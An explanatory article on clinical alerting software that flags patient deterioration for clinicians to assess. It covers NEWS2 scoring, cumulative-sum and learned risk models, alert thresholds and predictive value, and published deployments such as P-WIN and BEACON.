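# Clinical AI that alerts a clinician instead of diagnosing on its own

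## What an escalation-based system does

Clinical escalation software monitors patient data for worrying changes. When it detects one, it alerts a nurse or doctor and presents the evidence, and that person decides what the change means. In hospitals, escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority and skill to act on it. Some of this software looks for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Some looks for any clinical deterioration, meaning a worsening that may lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Other products examine kidney tests, heart tracings or scans. Most of this software draws its data from electronic health records.

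The alternative is an autonomous system, whose diagnosis or action takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Such systems are still the exception. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments as "substantially human-supervised".

### One patient, one night

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. She breathes 16 times a minute at 10 p.m., 20 times at 2 a.m. and 24 times at 6 a.m. A nurse who saw only one of the first two readings would not be worried by it, and the nurse who took the first has gone home long before the third.

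Software can compare the three if it has them. A nurse counts the breaths and types the number into the electronic health record. If the nurse waits until the end of a round to type it, the software gets the number an hour or two late. Long gaps between measurements also leave the software with out-of-date readings. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which sets out the scoring system for ward observations in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), recommends a new set at least every 12 hours when all of a patient's readings are normal. At that minimum, the woman could get worse all night before anyone took new readings.

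Next the software looks for a change. It may compare each reading with a fixed limit or with the patient's own earlier values, or feed many readings into a statistical model. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model of this kind at a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England. It recalculates a patient's risk from 20 items, including blood tests, oxygen saturation, frailty, and the lowest and highest blood pressure in the previous 12 hours. Any of these methods can miss the signal. NEWS2 gives no points for a breathing rate from 12 to 20, so the woman's rise from 16 to 20 adds nothing to her score. The Wigan model uses breathing rate only through the NEWS2 score, so it misses that rise too.

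A rule then determines whether the system alerts anyone to the change. The main part is the alert threshold, the score or measurement at which the system notifies someone. Many systems also have suppression rules, which withhold an alert in certain circumstances, such as when the same patient triggered one recently. Thresholds and suppression rules can reduce useless alerts, but they can also block useful ones.

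Suppose the woman's readings at six cross the threshold. The system may send an interruptive alert (a page, call or pop-up that requires immediate attention) or only change a passive display (a score or coloured icon that clinicians see when they look). An interruptive alert can go to the wrong person, such as a nurse whose shift has ended or a doctor too junior to order a transfer. In 2016 the Royal College of Emergency Medicine reported that common themes in a national database of clinical incidents included failure to recognise a deteriorating patient and failure to escalate an unstable one to a sufficiently senior practitioner.

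The right recipient may still be busy with another patient. If she is free, she goes to the bedside, listens to the chest, looks at the wound and asks about pain. She then acts on the alert or overrides it, which means dismissing it without doing what it suggests. If she finds pneumonia, she can start oxygen and antibiotics. A timely alert changes little when no effective treatment exists or intensive care has no bed.

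Afterwards, staff record what happened. The Royal College of Physicians wants them to write the clinical response on the observation chart and, if they don't act on a score, to give the reason in the notes. If staff skip this, the hospital cannot tell a sensible dismissal from a neglected alert, and it has no sound basis for changing the alert threshold.

### The evidence an alert carries

A message that a patient is "high risk" gives the doctor nothing to check. For the woman on the surgical ward, a useful alert would first show that her breathing rate had risen from 16 to 24 over eight hours, and that her pulse and temperature had risen over the same period. It would also show what the software compared these values with. A breathing rate of 24 is above the normal range for adults but may be usual for a patient with chronic lung disease. Joshi and colleagues complain that NEWS2 keeps alerting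 for such patients, whose readings are abnormal but stable.

The alert should also show which data are missing, because software often fills the gaps. The Wigan model uses the patient's last known value or, if there is none, may use one from similar patients or assume a normal result. One input, a blood marker of heart strain called B-type natriuretic peptide, was missing in 92% of cases. The developers assumed it was normal in those cases because doctors order the test when they suspect heart trouble. That is a reasonable guess, and the model performed about as well without the marker. But a doctor who reads "normal" should still know whether the laboratory measured it.

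The tool itself also has limits. The College says NEWS2 should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness, and warns that it may be unreliable after spinal cord injury. The limits of a statistical model can be harder to see. In Wigan, the model predicted lower risk for older and frailer patients, other things being equal. Joshi and colleagues think this is probably because doctors send the oldest and frailest patients to intensive care less often, so fewer of them have a recorded "deterioration". If they are right, the score partly reflects who gets an intensive-care bed, and a low score for a very frail patient is weak evidence that she is well.

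### Measuring whether the alerts are any good

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the system alerts, and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the system does not alert. One study that the College cites used an early warning score of 3 or more to identify emergency department patients at risk of severe sepsis, and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 77%. At those rates, the score would flag 93 of every 100 patients at risk and raise false alerts for 23 of every 100 others.

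Staff who receive alerts see how often they are right. This rate, the positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or soon develops, the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is, so when the condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if the system has good sensitivity and specificity. Lead time is the time between an alert and when clinicians would otherwise have recognised the problem. A case counts as missed if no alert fired or if the alert came without enough lead time to help.

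The Wigan figures show the trade-off between these measures. Joshi and colleagues first ran their model on 2,625 patients admitted between November 2024 and January 2025, of whom 3.3% went to intensive care or died in hospital. They then extended the count to 11,048 patients admitted up to September 2025. They compared the model's two thresholds, amber and a higher red one, with a NEWS2 score of 7, the level that triggers an emergency response.

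| Alert | Sensitivity, first three months | Sensitivity, to September 2025 | Positive predictive value, first three months | Positive predictive value, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 32% | 16% | 11% |
| Model, amber | 20% | 17% | 45% | 29% |
| Model, red | 14% | 12% | 60% | 39% |

The paper's summary describes the model's sensitivity as "comparable" to that of NEWS2, which is generous because the red alert caught well under half as many deteriorations. Each alert was more credible, but much of that gain was lost over the longer period. Joshi and colleagues accept that some deteriorations would go unnoticed if staff relied on the red alert alone, and for now they propose running the model alongside NEWS2.

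They also report that 82% of the red alerts that preceded a deterioration came within 24 hours of it, compared with 43% for NEWS2. They count this as a merit because an alarm four days early mostly wastes a visit. The interval from alert to transfer or death is easier to measure than lead time, but it can mislead, since a nurse may have been worried about the patient for six hours before the software reacted. Scoring alerts by what happens next also counts an alert as false when the doctor responds and treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care.

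### Scores and response teams before AI

Hospitals had built most of this chain before anyone added machine learning to it. Track-and-trigger systems ask nurses to score routine measurements and to call for help when the score passes a set level. By the 2000s British hospitals used many different versions, and staff who moved between wards had to relearn the local one. The Royal College of Physicians issued a single score in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in December 2017.

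NEWS2 gives each of six measurements 0 to 3 points, with more points the further the measurement is from normal in either direction. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The invented patient's measurements through the night are shown below, with the points in brackets.

| Measurement | 10 pm | 2 am | 6 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 20 (0) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing air | 97% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) |
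| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 126 (0) | 118 (0) | 108 (1) |
| Pulse per minute | 82 (0) | 94 (1) | 108 (1) |
| Consciousness | alert (0) | alert (0) | alert (0) |
| Temperature, °C | 37.1 (0) | 37.7 (0) | 38.3 (1) |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 6 |

None of the six readings at six in the morning is extreme, but together they put her over the threshold. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a response for each total. At 2, a registered nurse assesses her and decides whether to measure more often or to escalate. At 5 or more, the nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness, and observations are taken at least hourly. If the patient may also have an infection, staff should suspect sepsis. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills provides an emergency response, and the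 patient is monitored continuously.

The College's working group knew it was trading workload against missed patients. The 2012 version treated one extreme reading (3 points on a single measurement) as equal to a total of 5. A later analysis found that escalating on single extreme readings would raise workload by 40% but detection of bad outcomes by only 3%, so the 2017 revision gave these readings a lower level of alert. The workload from the remaining alerts is less clear, because the same document gives two different estimates of how common scores of 5 or more are: about 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions area, and about 20% of observation sets in a large hospital.

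Clinicians do not have to follow a NEWS2 score. Concern about a patient overrides a low score, and a nurse who thinks a score is too high should raise it with someone more senior.

A rapid response team is a group of critical-care staff whom a ward can call to assess a patient at the bedside. According to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, the idea goes back to Ken Hillman, an Australian intensive-care specialist who argued that critical care should reach patients anywhere in the hospital. Researchers call detecting the problem and alerting the team the afferent limb, which is where escalation software works, and they call the team's response the efferent limb. An intensive-care doctor usually leads the team in Australia, while nurses often lead it in England and the United States, according to *Rapid Response Teams in low and middle-income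 countries*. Some hospitals have two tiers of response. In *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*, Basic and Ní Chróinín (2023) counted 433 calls to the emergency team and 1,395 lower-tier clinical reviews among 3,910 older patients at a hospital in Sydney.

Hospitals with rapid response teams have tended to see fewer cardiac arrests and deaths on their wards. These are associations, and the hospitals may have made other improvements at the same time. The benefit also varies between hospitals, and *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* attributes much of the difference to thin staffing, unclear protocols and weak feedback. Staff also hesitate to call, as the title of a study of nurses' experiences suggests. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* cites research linking late calls to longer stays and higher mortality. Software that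 calls automatically removes that hesitation, but it lacks a nurse's sense of whether a particular call is worth making.

### Alerting, advising and acting

Several arrangements lie between showing a doctor a number and treating the patient. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts them into five levels, A0 to A4. The last column below applies each level to the woman on the surgical ward.

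| Level | Name | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show her readings and their trend |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest that the doctor consider sepsis and take blood cultures |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the orders and release them only when a doctor approves them for her |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Place the orders within set limits, with no approval for her case |
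| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjust her treatment as her condition changes |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, so someone must knowingly approve them for that specific patient. A3 does not require this approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for a clinician and placing an order. Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have different levels for different jobs.

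Under these definitions, an escalation-based system is A0 if its alert only reports the change and A1 if the alert also recommends a response. The fit is slightly awkward because the system takes one action on its own, sending the page, which may pull a doctor away from another patient.

Experts disagree about how far up the scale medicine should go. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, uses its own four-level scale in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) and finds that most commercial products are on the lower two levels, "assistive" and "semi-autonomous". It argues that medicine will get the full value of AI only by moving to the upper two, where software acts under supervision or fully alone. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate.

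### Why leave the decision to a clinician

The most obvious reason to alert a clinician instead of diagnosing is that a clinician can examine the patient. Pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, pain or fear may each cause a patient to take 24 breaths a minute, and a few minutes at the bedside can help the clinician tell which is responsible.

She also knows things that the record lacks or holds in a form that software cannot use. The Wigan model leaves out diagnoses because doctors there write them in free text on ward rounds, and coders enter the standard version only after the patient has gone home. A doctor who operated on the woman two days ago knows which procedure the patient had and what tends to go wrong afterwards. The third reason is responsibility. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* says that clinicians must make the final decisions and take responsibility for them,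 even when software is able to act.

All of this depends on a clinician having time to respond. The Royal College of Physicians says that NEWS2 "will only work if" trained staff take the measurements and competent responders are available around the clock. In 2019, a teaching hospital in Nigeria set up a rapid response team of four. Over seven months, the wards called the team 95 times. Nobody came for 11 of those calls, and the full team never assembled. Staff who missed a call said they had been kept by other clinical work, according to *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system*. When someone did come, the first responder took an average of 13 minutes to arrive. Richer hospitals have more staff, but they also have software that can greatly increase the number of calls. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that adding decision support without changing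 the workflow increases clinicians' workload and their risk of burnout.

Lack of time also undermines the argument from responsibility. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that a human override does not ensure effective control once it is too late to correct the course. The clinician may still be blamed. HLTH (2026) uses the term "liability sink" for a person who is held responsible for a system's failures without a real chance to prevent them. HLTH organises industry events, so it is a source of opinion more than evidence.

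Urgency can therefore be an argument for or against autonomy. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* lists time-critical consequences among the reasons to keep a task with a physician, but an advocate of autonomy can reply that waiting for a physician does the most harm in urgent cases. That reply is strongest when the remedy is itself a decision, such as changing the dose of a drug, and weaker on a hospital ward. In a Portuguese study summarised in *Emergency critical care*, the most common bedside interventions by emergency teams were giving fluids, ventilating patients with a bag and mask, and putting in drips, and the median visit lasted 35 minutes. Even if software had full authority to order those treatments, someone would still have to carry them out.

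## Detecting a change and setting the alert threshold

Designers of alerting software have to decide what counts as a change and how large it must be to trigger an alert. The definition of a change determines which kinds of deterioration the system can detect, and the threshold determines how many false alerts staff will get for each deteriorating patient it identifies.

### Fixed limits and personal baselines

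The simplest method compares each reading with a limit that is the same for every patient. NEWS2 uses several such limits for each measurement. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a rising breathing rate scores 2 points at 21 breaths per minute and 3 at 25. A nurse can apply the chart on paper, and a doctor who doubts the result can check it in seconds. The weakness is that a rise within the normal band, such as the surgical patient's from 16 to 20, scores no points.

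A second method measures how far a patient has drifted from her own normal values. One way to do this is the cumulative sum, a technique from industrial quality control. The principle, according to iTeh's *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard, is to subtract a target value from each observation and keep a running total of the differences. One small difference means little, but several in the same direction soon add up. For a patient's readings, the running total is:

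S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S(t) is the total after reading t, and z(t) is how far that reading is from the patient's baseline, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much her readings normally vary. The software subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation does not build up. It never lets the total fall below zero, because a run of low readings would otherwise hide a later rise. The software alerts when the total exceeds a set limit, usually called h.

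Suppose a patient normally takes 16 breaths a minute, with a standard deviation of 2. The allowance is 0.5 and the alert limit is 4.

| Reading | Breaths per minute | z | Calculation | Running total | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

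The software alerts at the fourth reading because the patient has stayed above her baseline for four readings in a row. The fourth reading is no higher than the third, and NEWS2 gives all four zero points.

The same arithmetic makes the method slow to react to a sudden jump. If the total is 0 and the next reading is 25, z is 4.5 and the total rises only to 4.0, which does not exceed the limit. NEWS2 gives that single reading 3 points, and the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets an urgent ward-based response for it. A hospital that used cumulative sums would therefore want to keep its fixed limits too.

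Designers choose k and h based on how often the method will raise a false alarm. The statistics software company SigmaXL gives 0.5 as the typical value of k, which suits detecting a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Its *Tabular CUSUM* explains that an h of 4 detects small shifts sooner than an h of 5 but gives more false alarms. The software company SAS describes the usual measure of this trade-off, the average run length, which is the expected number of readings before an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. By a standard approximation, with k at 0.5 and h at 4, a stable patient would have one false alert in about 340 readings, and a shift of one standard deviation would take about eight readings to detect.

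A ward of 30 patients with four sets of observations a day collects 120 breathing rates daily, so a rate of one false alert in 340 readings means about one every three days. If the software also kept a total for each of the other five NEWS2 measurements, the ward would get about two false alerts a day. The approximation assumes that each reading varies independently of the last, which is rarely true of a sick person.

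The baseline causes more trouble than the formula because patients are often already ill when they first come to hospital, and software that treats the first day's readings as normal will build the illness into the baseline. Readings from staff or sensors must also be frequent enough for the cumulative sum to give an earlier warning. At the Royal College of Physicians' minimum of one set every 12 hours, four readings take 36 hours. The woman on the surgical ward had rates of 16, 20 and 24 through the night. With the same baseline and settings, her running total would be 0, then 1.5, then 5.0, and the software would alert at 6 a.m., the same time her NEWS2 score crossed its threshold.

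### Comparison with past patients

The remaining methods use other people's records. An outlier method asks whether something about this patient is unusual compared with similar patients in the past. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, applied this idea to treatment decisions instead of vital signs. Their software learned from old records how likely doctors were to give a certain drug or order a certain test for a patient in a given state. It then gave each new decision an anomaly score:

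Anomaly = 1 − P(decision | patient's state)

If 97% of similar patients had their heparin (a drug that prevents clots) stopped when their platelet count fell, a decision to continue it would score 0.97. The software could then alert a doctor even if nobody had written a rule about heparin and platelets. This is the method's main attraction, since expert rules take a long time to write and cover only the problems their writers thought of.

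Hauskrecht and colleagues built the models on records of heart-surgery patients in the Pittsburgh area from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on patients from 2005 and 2006. Fifteen critical-care experts then judged 222 of the alerts. They considered between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was, with the highest rate for the strongest outliers. The result was promising, but the experts were reading old records and didn't have to interrupt a ward round to deal with the alerts. The method also takes usual practice as its standard, so it will flag a doctor who rightly departs from a bad habit and miss an error that everyone makes.

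A learned risk score, such as the Wigan model, predicts the outcome directly. Developers collect records of past patients, mark which patients deteriorated, and fit a model that estimates risk from a patient's current data. A learned score can give weight to a slight rise in breathing rate when blood pressure is falling and ignore it otherwise, which a table of points cannot do. But the model also learns from how doctors behaved, as the Wigan model probably did with frail patients.

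BEACON, a machine-learning score at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged its calculations over 114 days and 212 admissions. They took the predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed and sorted them by the age of the latest result from the lactate blood test, which helps reveal failing circulation. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

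The likely reason is that doctors order lactate tests when they are worried. In the training data, a long gap since the last test usually meant that nobody was worried, so the model partly learned to associate the gap with health. BEACON's developers tested for this effect but found only a minor one. Their test excluded periods with missing lactate or blood pressure values, which is when the effect is strongest. Noori and colleagues warn that a clinician may mistake the falling score for improvement when the data are just out of date. Lowering the alert threshold would be a poor remedy, because a threshold low enough to flag a risk of 0.01 would also flag many stable patients.

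### How many alerts are right

Every detection method produces a number, and someone has to choose the value at which the system alerts. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) determine the positive predictive value.

To derive it, take any group of patients. The share who have the condition and trigger an alert is sensitivity × prevalence. The share who do not have it and trigger an alert anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). All alerts come from one of these two groups, which gives:

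Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hypothetical hospital, the condition develops during 500 of 10,000 admissions. The hospital can run its software at a looser or stricter setting.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| True alerts | 400 | 250 |
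| False alerts | 1,900 | 475 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 250 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 34% |

About one in six alerts at the looser setting is right, but the additional alerts are less accurate than that average. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one adds 150 true alerts and 1,425 false ones, so fewer than one in ten of the extra alerts is right. If the condition were rarer, an even smaller share of alerts would be right. With 100 cases in 10,000 admissions and the same sensitivity and specificity, the looser setting would produce 80 true alerts and 1,980 false ones, a positive predictive value of 4%.

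The formula also helps to explain the main published comparison between simple point scores and statistical models. In *Statistical Modeling and Aggregate-Weighted Scoring Systems in Prediction of Mortality* (2019), Linnen, Escobar and colleagues reviewed six American studies that had tried both kinds of system on the same ward patients. After adjusting the results to a common deterioration rate of 4%, they found that staff would have to assess 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating if they used the statistical models, and 7.1 if they used the point scores. At a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 87%, the formula gives a predictive value of 14%, or 7.1 patients per true case. Raising specificity to 92%, the average for the statistical models, lowers the number to 4.8, so a difference of five percentage points in specificity accounts for nearly all of the gap.

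All six studies used old records, and the reviewers thought the comparison might favour the statistical models, because developers had tested these on the same populations they were built from. The reviewers also could not tell how many of the flagged patients were already under a doctor's care for the same problem. The Wigan model's red alerts were right more often than NEWS2's, but they missed more patients.

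An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose staff act on 80% of alerts at the stricter setting, reaching 200 of the 250 patients with true alerts. The looser setting produces 400 true alerts, so staff must act on more than half of them to reach more patients. Clinicians override well over half of some kinds of drug warning, so the looser setting could easily do worse. Even if staff acted on exactly half of the alerts at the looser setting, they would act on 1,150 to help the same 200 patients they could have helped by acting on 580 at the stricter one.

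This calculation assumes that staff respond to true and false alerts at the same rate. If nurses can tell from the evidence in an alert whether the patient needs a visit, the looser setting becomes more attractive, because most of the alerts they skip will be false.

### What a false alert costs

There is a standard way to choose a threshold from the value of being right and the cost of being wrong. Let B be the benefit of a true alert and C the cost of a false one, and suppose a patient's risk is p. An alert for this patient brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worth sending when:

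pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a true alert (B) equals the harm of a false one (C), the system should alert only when the risk is above 50%. If B is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 19 times it falls to 5%. In the invented hospital, the extra alerts at the looser setting are worth having if 150B is more than 1,425C, or B is more than 9.5 times C. The rule does not determine the values of B and C. A surgeon and a ward manager may disagree about how many wasted visits one earlier diagnosis is worth, but with the formula they can at least see that this is where they disagree.

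The rule also assumes that C is the same for every alert. Fatigue breaks this assumption, because a false alert affects how staff treat the next one. Suppose the looser setting lowers the response rate from 80% to 50%. Staff would then act on 200 of the 400 true alerts instead of 320. The 1,425 extra false alerts would lead to 120 fewer responses to patients who needed them, or about one for every 12 false alerts. Each extra false alert therefore loses about a twelfth of B, even without counting the bedside visit itself. The formula leaves out this loss because it is applied to one patient at a time, and the loss falls on a different patient on a different day.

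Limited staffing breaks the assumption in another way. On a quiet shift, a false alert may take five minutes of a nurse's time. On a busy one, another patient waits while she answers it. If that patient has a 10% risk of the condition, the false alert may also lose a tenth of B. C therefore changes from hour to hour, so no single threshold is right all day.

### When staff can check only so many patients

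*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how limited staffing should affect the alert threshold. In its model, every patient has some chance of being checked without an alert, perhaps because a colleague has asked for a check. An alert raises that chance. Staff can carry out only a fixed number of checks, and when there are more requests than that, staff in the basic version of the model carry out a random selection of them.

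In one of their examples, 100 people have risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the software ranks them perfectly by risk. Each person has a 10% chance of prompting a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one, and staff can carry out 20 checks. Their figures give the following results, with the last column calculated from the average risks in each group.

| Share of people flagged | Checks requested | Checks carried out | Expected true cases among those checked |
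|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging only 10% of people leaves staff with time for five more checks and finds about four fewer true cases. Flagging 20% fills their time exactly. Flagging 30% does slightly better, even though staff cannot do any more checks, because some checks go to unflagged, lower-risk people, and more alerts for high-risk people crowd these out. At 40%, the additional alerts go to lower-risk people, who start to take places from those at the highest risk. The difference between 20%, 30% and 40% is tiny in this example, and a hospital would miss far more cases by leaving staff idle.

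In general, the system should flag at least enough patients to fill the available staff time, and more only while doing so raises the average risk of the patients who get checked. If staff never checked anyone without an alert, the system should flag just enough patients to fill their time. The best threshold therefore depends on staffing. With the same 100 people, the system should flag 60% of them if staff can check 40, and 30% if staff can check 10.

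Chan and colleagues then ran a simulation with 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system, which was considering a new way of alerting staff to sepsis. A physician assistant (a clinician who works with doctors) would watch over about 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and check on those the software flagged. The researchers counted how many patients about to develop sepsis would be checked within the shift. They compared the best threshold for each level of staffing with two fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients.

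The fixed thresholds reached up to 40% fewer cases than the best threshold. To make up a 40% loss, the hospital would need about 67% more staff time. When the assistant could check only a few patients, the best threshold for the sepsis score sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, flagged the top 8%, or 16 of 200 patients, while the fixed thresholds flagged 40 and 80. When the assistant had plenty of time, the fixed thresholds were too strict and left some of that time unused.

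The simulation also casts doubt on hospitals' use of the area under the curve, or AUC, to choose between products. Developers usually report this measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and a score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The Epic score had an AUC of 0.826, and a model that Chan and colleagues trained for comparison had 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the second model found 13% more cases on average, and up to 23% more. AUC covers performance at every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. The second model was better at the strict thresholds.

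AUC can also be high when most alerts would be false. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) cites a model for predicting cardiac arrest in intensive care with an AUC of 0.881. The model's positive predictive value, averaged across different levels of sensitivity, was much lower, at 0.104, because cardiac arrest is rare.

The New York figures need some caution. A clinician at the hospital estimated the chances of a check, 10% without an alert and 60% with one, from experience. The main model also leaves out fatigue, since it keeps the effect of an alert the same however many alerts there are. If people respond less as alerts increase, sending more alerts than staff have time for will do more harm than the model predicts. However, Chan and colleagues show that when staff tend to check the sicker patients on their own initiative, the software can be stricter about when to send an alert,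 so the ward needs fewer of them.

### P-WIN in a children's intensive care unit

Most of these quantities appear in *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested a learned risk score called P-WIN on 1,005 patients in the paediatric intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia between January and April 2026. Every 30 minutes, P-WIN calculated each patient's risk from 550 items in the electronic health record, but it sent no alerts to staff. The score was meant to predict cardiopulmonary resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline, and unplanned insertion of a breathing tube.

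The developers set the threshold at the value at which P-WIN had detected 80% of events in older records from 2021 and 2022. They did not weigh B against C to choose it. An event counted as detected if an alert came between one and 24 hours before it. They compared P-WIN with the unit's existing rule-based warning tool and with the meetings, or huddles, that staff hold every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients.

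| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Huddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | not measured |
| Positive predictive value, per admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value, per alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |

P-WIN sent more alerts than the rule-based tool, which alone would help it detect more events. When the researchers raised its threshold so that both tools sent the same number of alerts, P-WIN still detected 61% of events, compared with 39% for the rule-based tool. This fairer comparison shows that P-WIN is better at ranking patients. Most of the improvement did not depend on having 550 inputs, because a version with 12 detected 69% of events with the same number of alerts. The huddle figure is a weaker measure of human judgement than it seems, because staff there were also looking for other risks, such as a child who might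 struggle after a breathing tube was removed.

The two predictive values differ because one patient can trigger many alerts. The 12% figure counts each admission once, as a success or failure. About 300 of the 1,132 admissions had at least one alert, and in 36 of them the alert correctly preceded the child's first event. The 4% figure counts every alert separately, as a nurse would experience them. The unit usually had about 96 patients, so at the average alert rate, staff would receive about 20 alerts a day, with fewer than one followed by an event. Tweedy and colleagues accept that 4% may be too low for a system that interrupts people with every alert. They suggest showing moderate risks on a passive display or raising them at huddles, and keeping active notifications for the highest scores.

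The 73% covers 99 events in only 62 patients, and a child who has already had one crisis is easier to recognise as high-risk. P-WIN alerted in the right period for 36 of the 62 first events, or 58%. It did worst soon after admission. The events it missed came a median of 25 hours into the stay, compared with 151 hours for those it detected. Both the software and the staff have the least information about children who deteriorate on their first day.

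A single threshold may also miss more patients in some groups than in others. P-WIN detected 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The numbers were small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it is large enough to check in a longer trial.

P-WIN's high risk estimates were too high and its low ones too low. This would be a problem for a hospital that applied the C/(B + C) rule directly, because a patient with a score of 10% might not have a 10% risk. It has little effect if the hospital chooses its threshold by counting alerts and detected events, as the developers did.

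### Withholding and delaying alerts

Suppression rules can further reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold. P-WIN uses a 12-hour refractory period after each alert, during which it sends no more alerts about the same patient. Without this rule, a child whose score stayed above the threshold could trigger an alert every 30 minutes. Even with it, some children had an alert almost every 12 hours for the three days before their first event, and after the fourth or fifth alert, staff would probably have learned little from another. The rule also creates a risk, because a patient may become much worse three hours after an alert and the system will not send another for nine more hours. A designer could reduce this risk by allowing a new alert during the refractory period if the score rises much further.

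A persistence rule waits for a change to last before alerting. Hauskrecht and colleagues calculated each anomaly score at two successive points in time and used the lower one as the alert score. If a decision scored 0.95 one morning and 0.40 the next because the patient's condition had changed, the alert score would be 0.40 and the doctor would not be alerted. This filters out decisions that look strange only briefly. It also delays every alert by one step, which was 24 hours in their data. That may be acceptable for a question about a long-running prescription, but a patient who is struggling to breathe cannot wait a day for confirmation. The cumulative sum has a gentler form of persistence, since either several mild readings or a few severe ones can reach the limit.

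Some suppression rules silence alerts during periods when they are known to be unhelpful. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, has suppression rules for its deterioration alerts, and the Bern hospital added one to BEACON after clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. Noori and colleagues checked the complaint against their log and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later went into circulatory or respiratory failure as for those who remained stable, so the alarms were almost no help in predicting who would deteriorate. Doctors were also likely to be at the bedside already, since new intensive care patients get a great deal of attention.

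The hospital decided to stop notifying physicians of alarms in the first hour. The rule removes about one alarm in six and probably does little harm. It is a good example of an evidence-based suppression rule, because staff noticed a problem and someone measured it before changing the system. In Bern, by contrast, no clinician complained about the stale laboratory results, because nobody notices an alarm that fails to sound. The fault was found only because the log also included calculations that triggered no alarm.

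In the log, 74% of patients had a lactate test in the four hours after one of the remaining circulatory alarms, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently. If the alarms did prompt tests, they also changed the data BEACON used for its next predictions.

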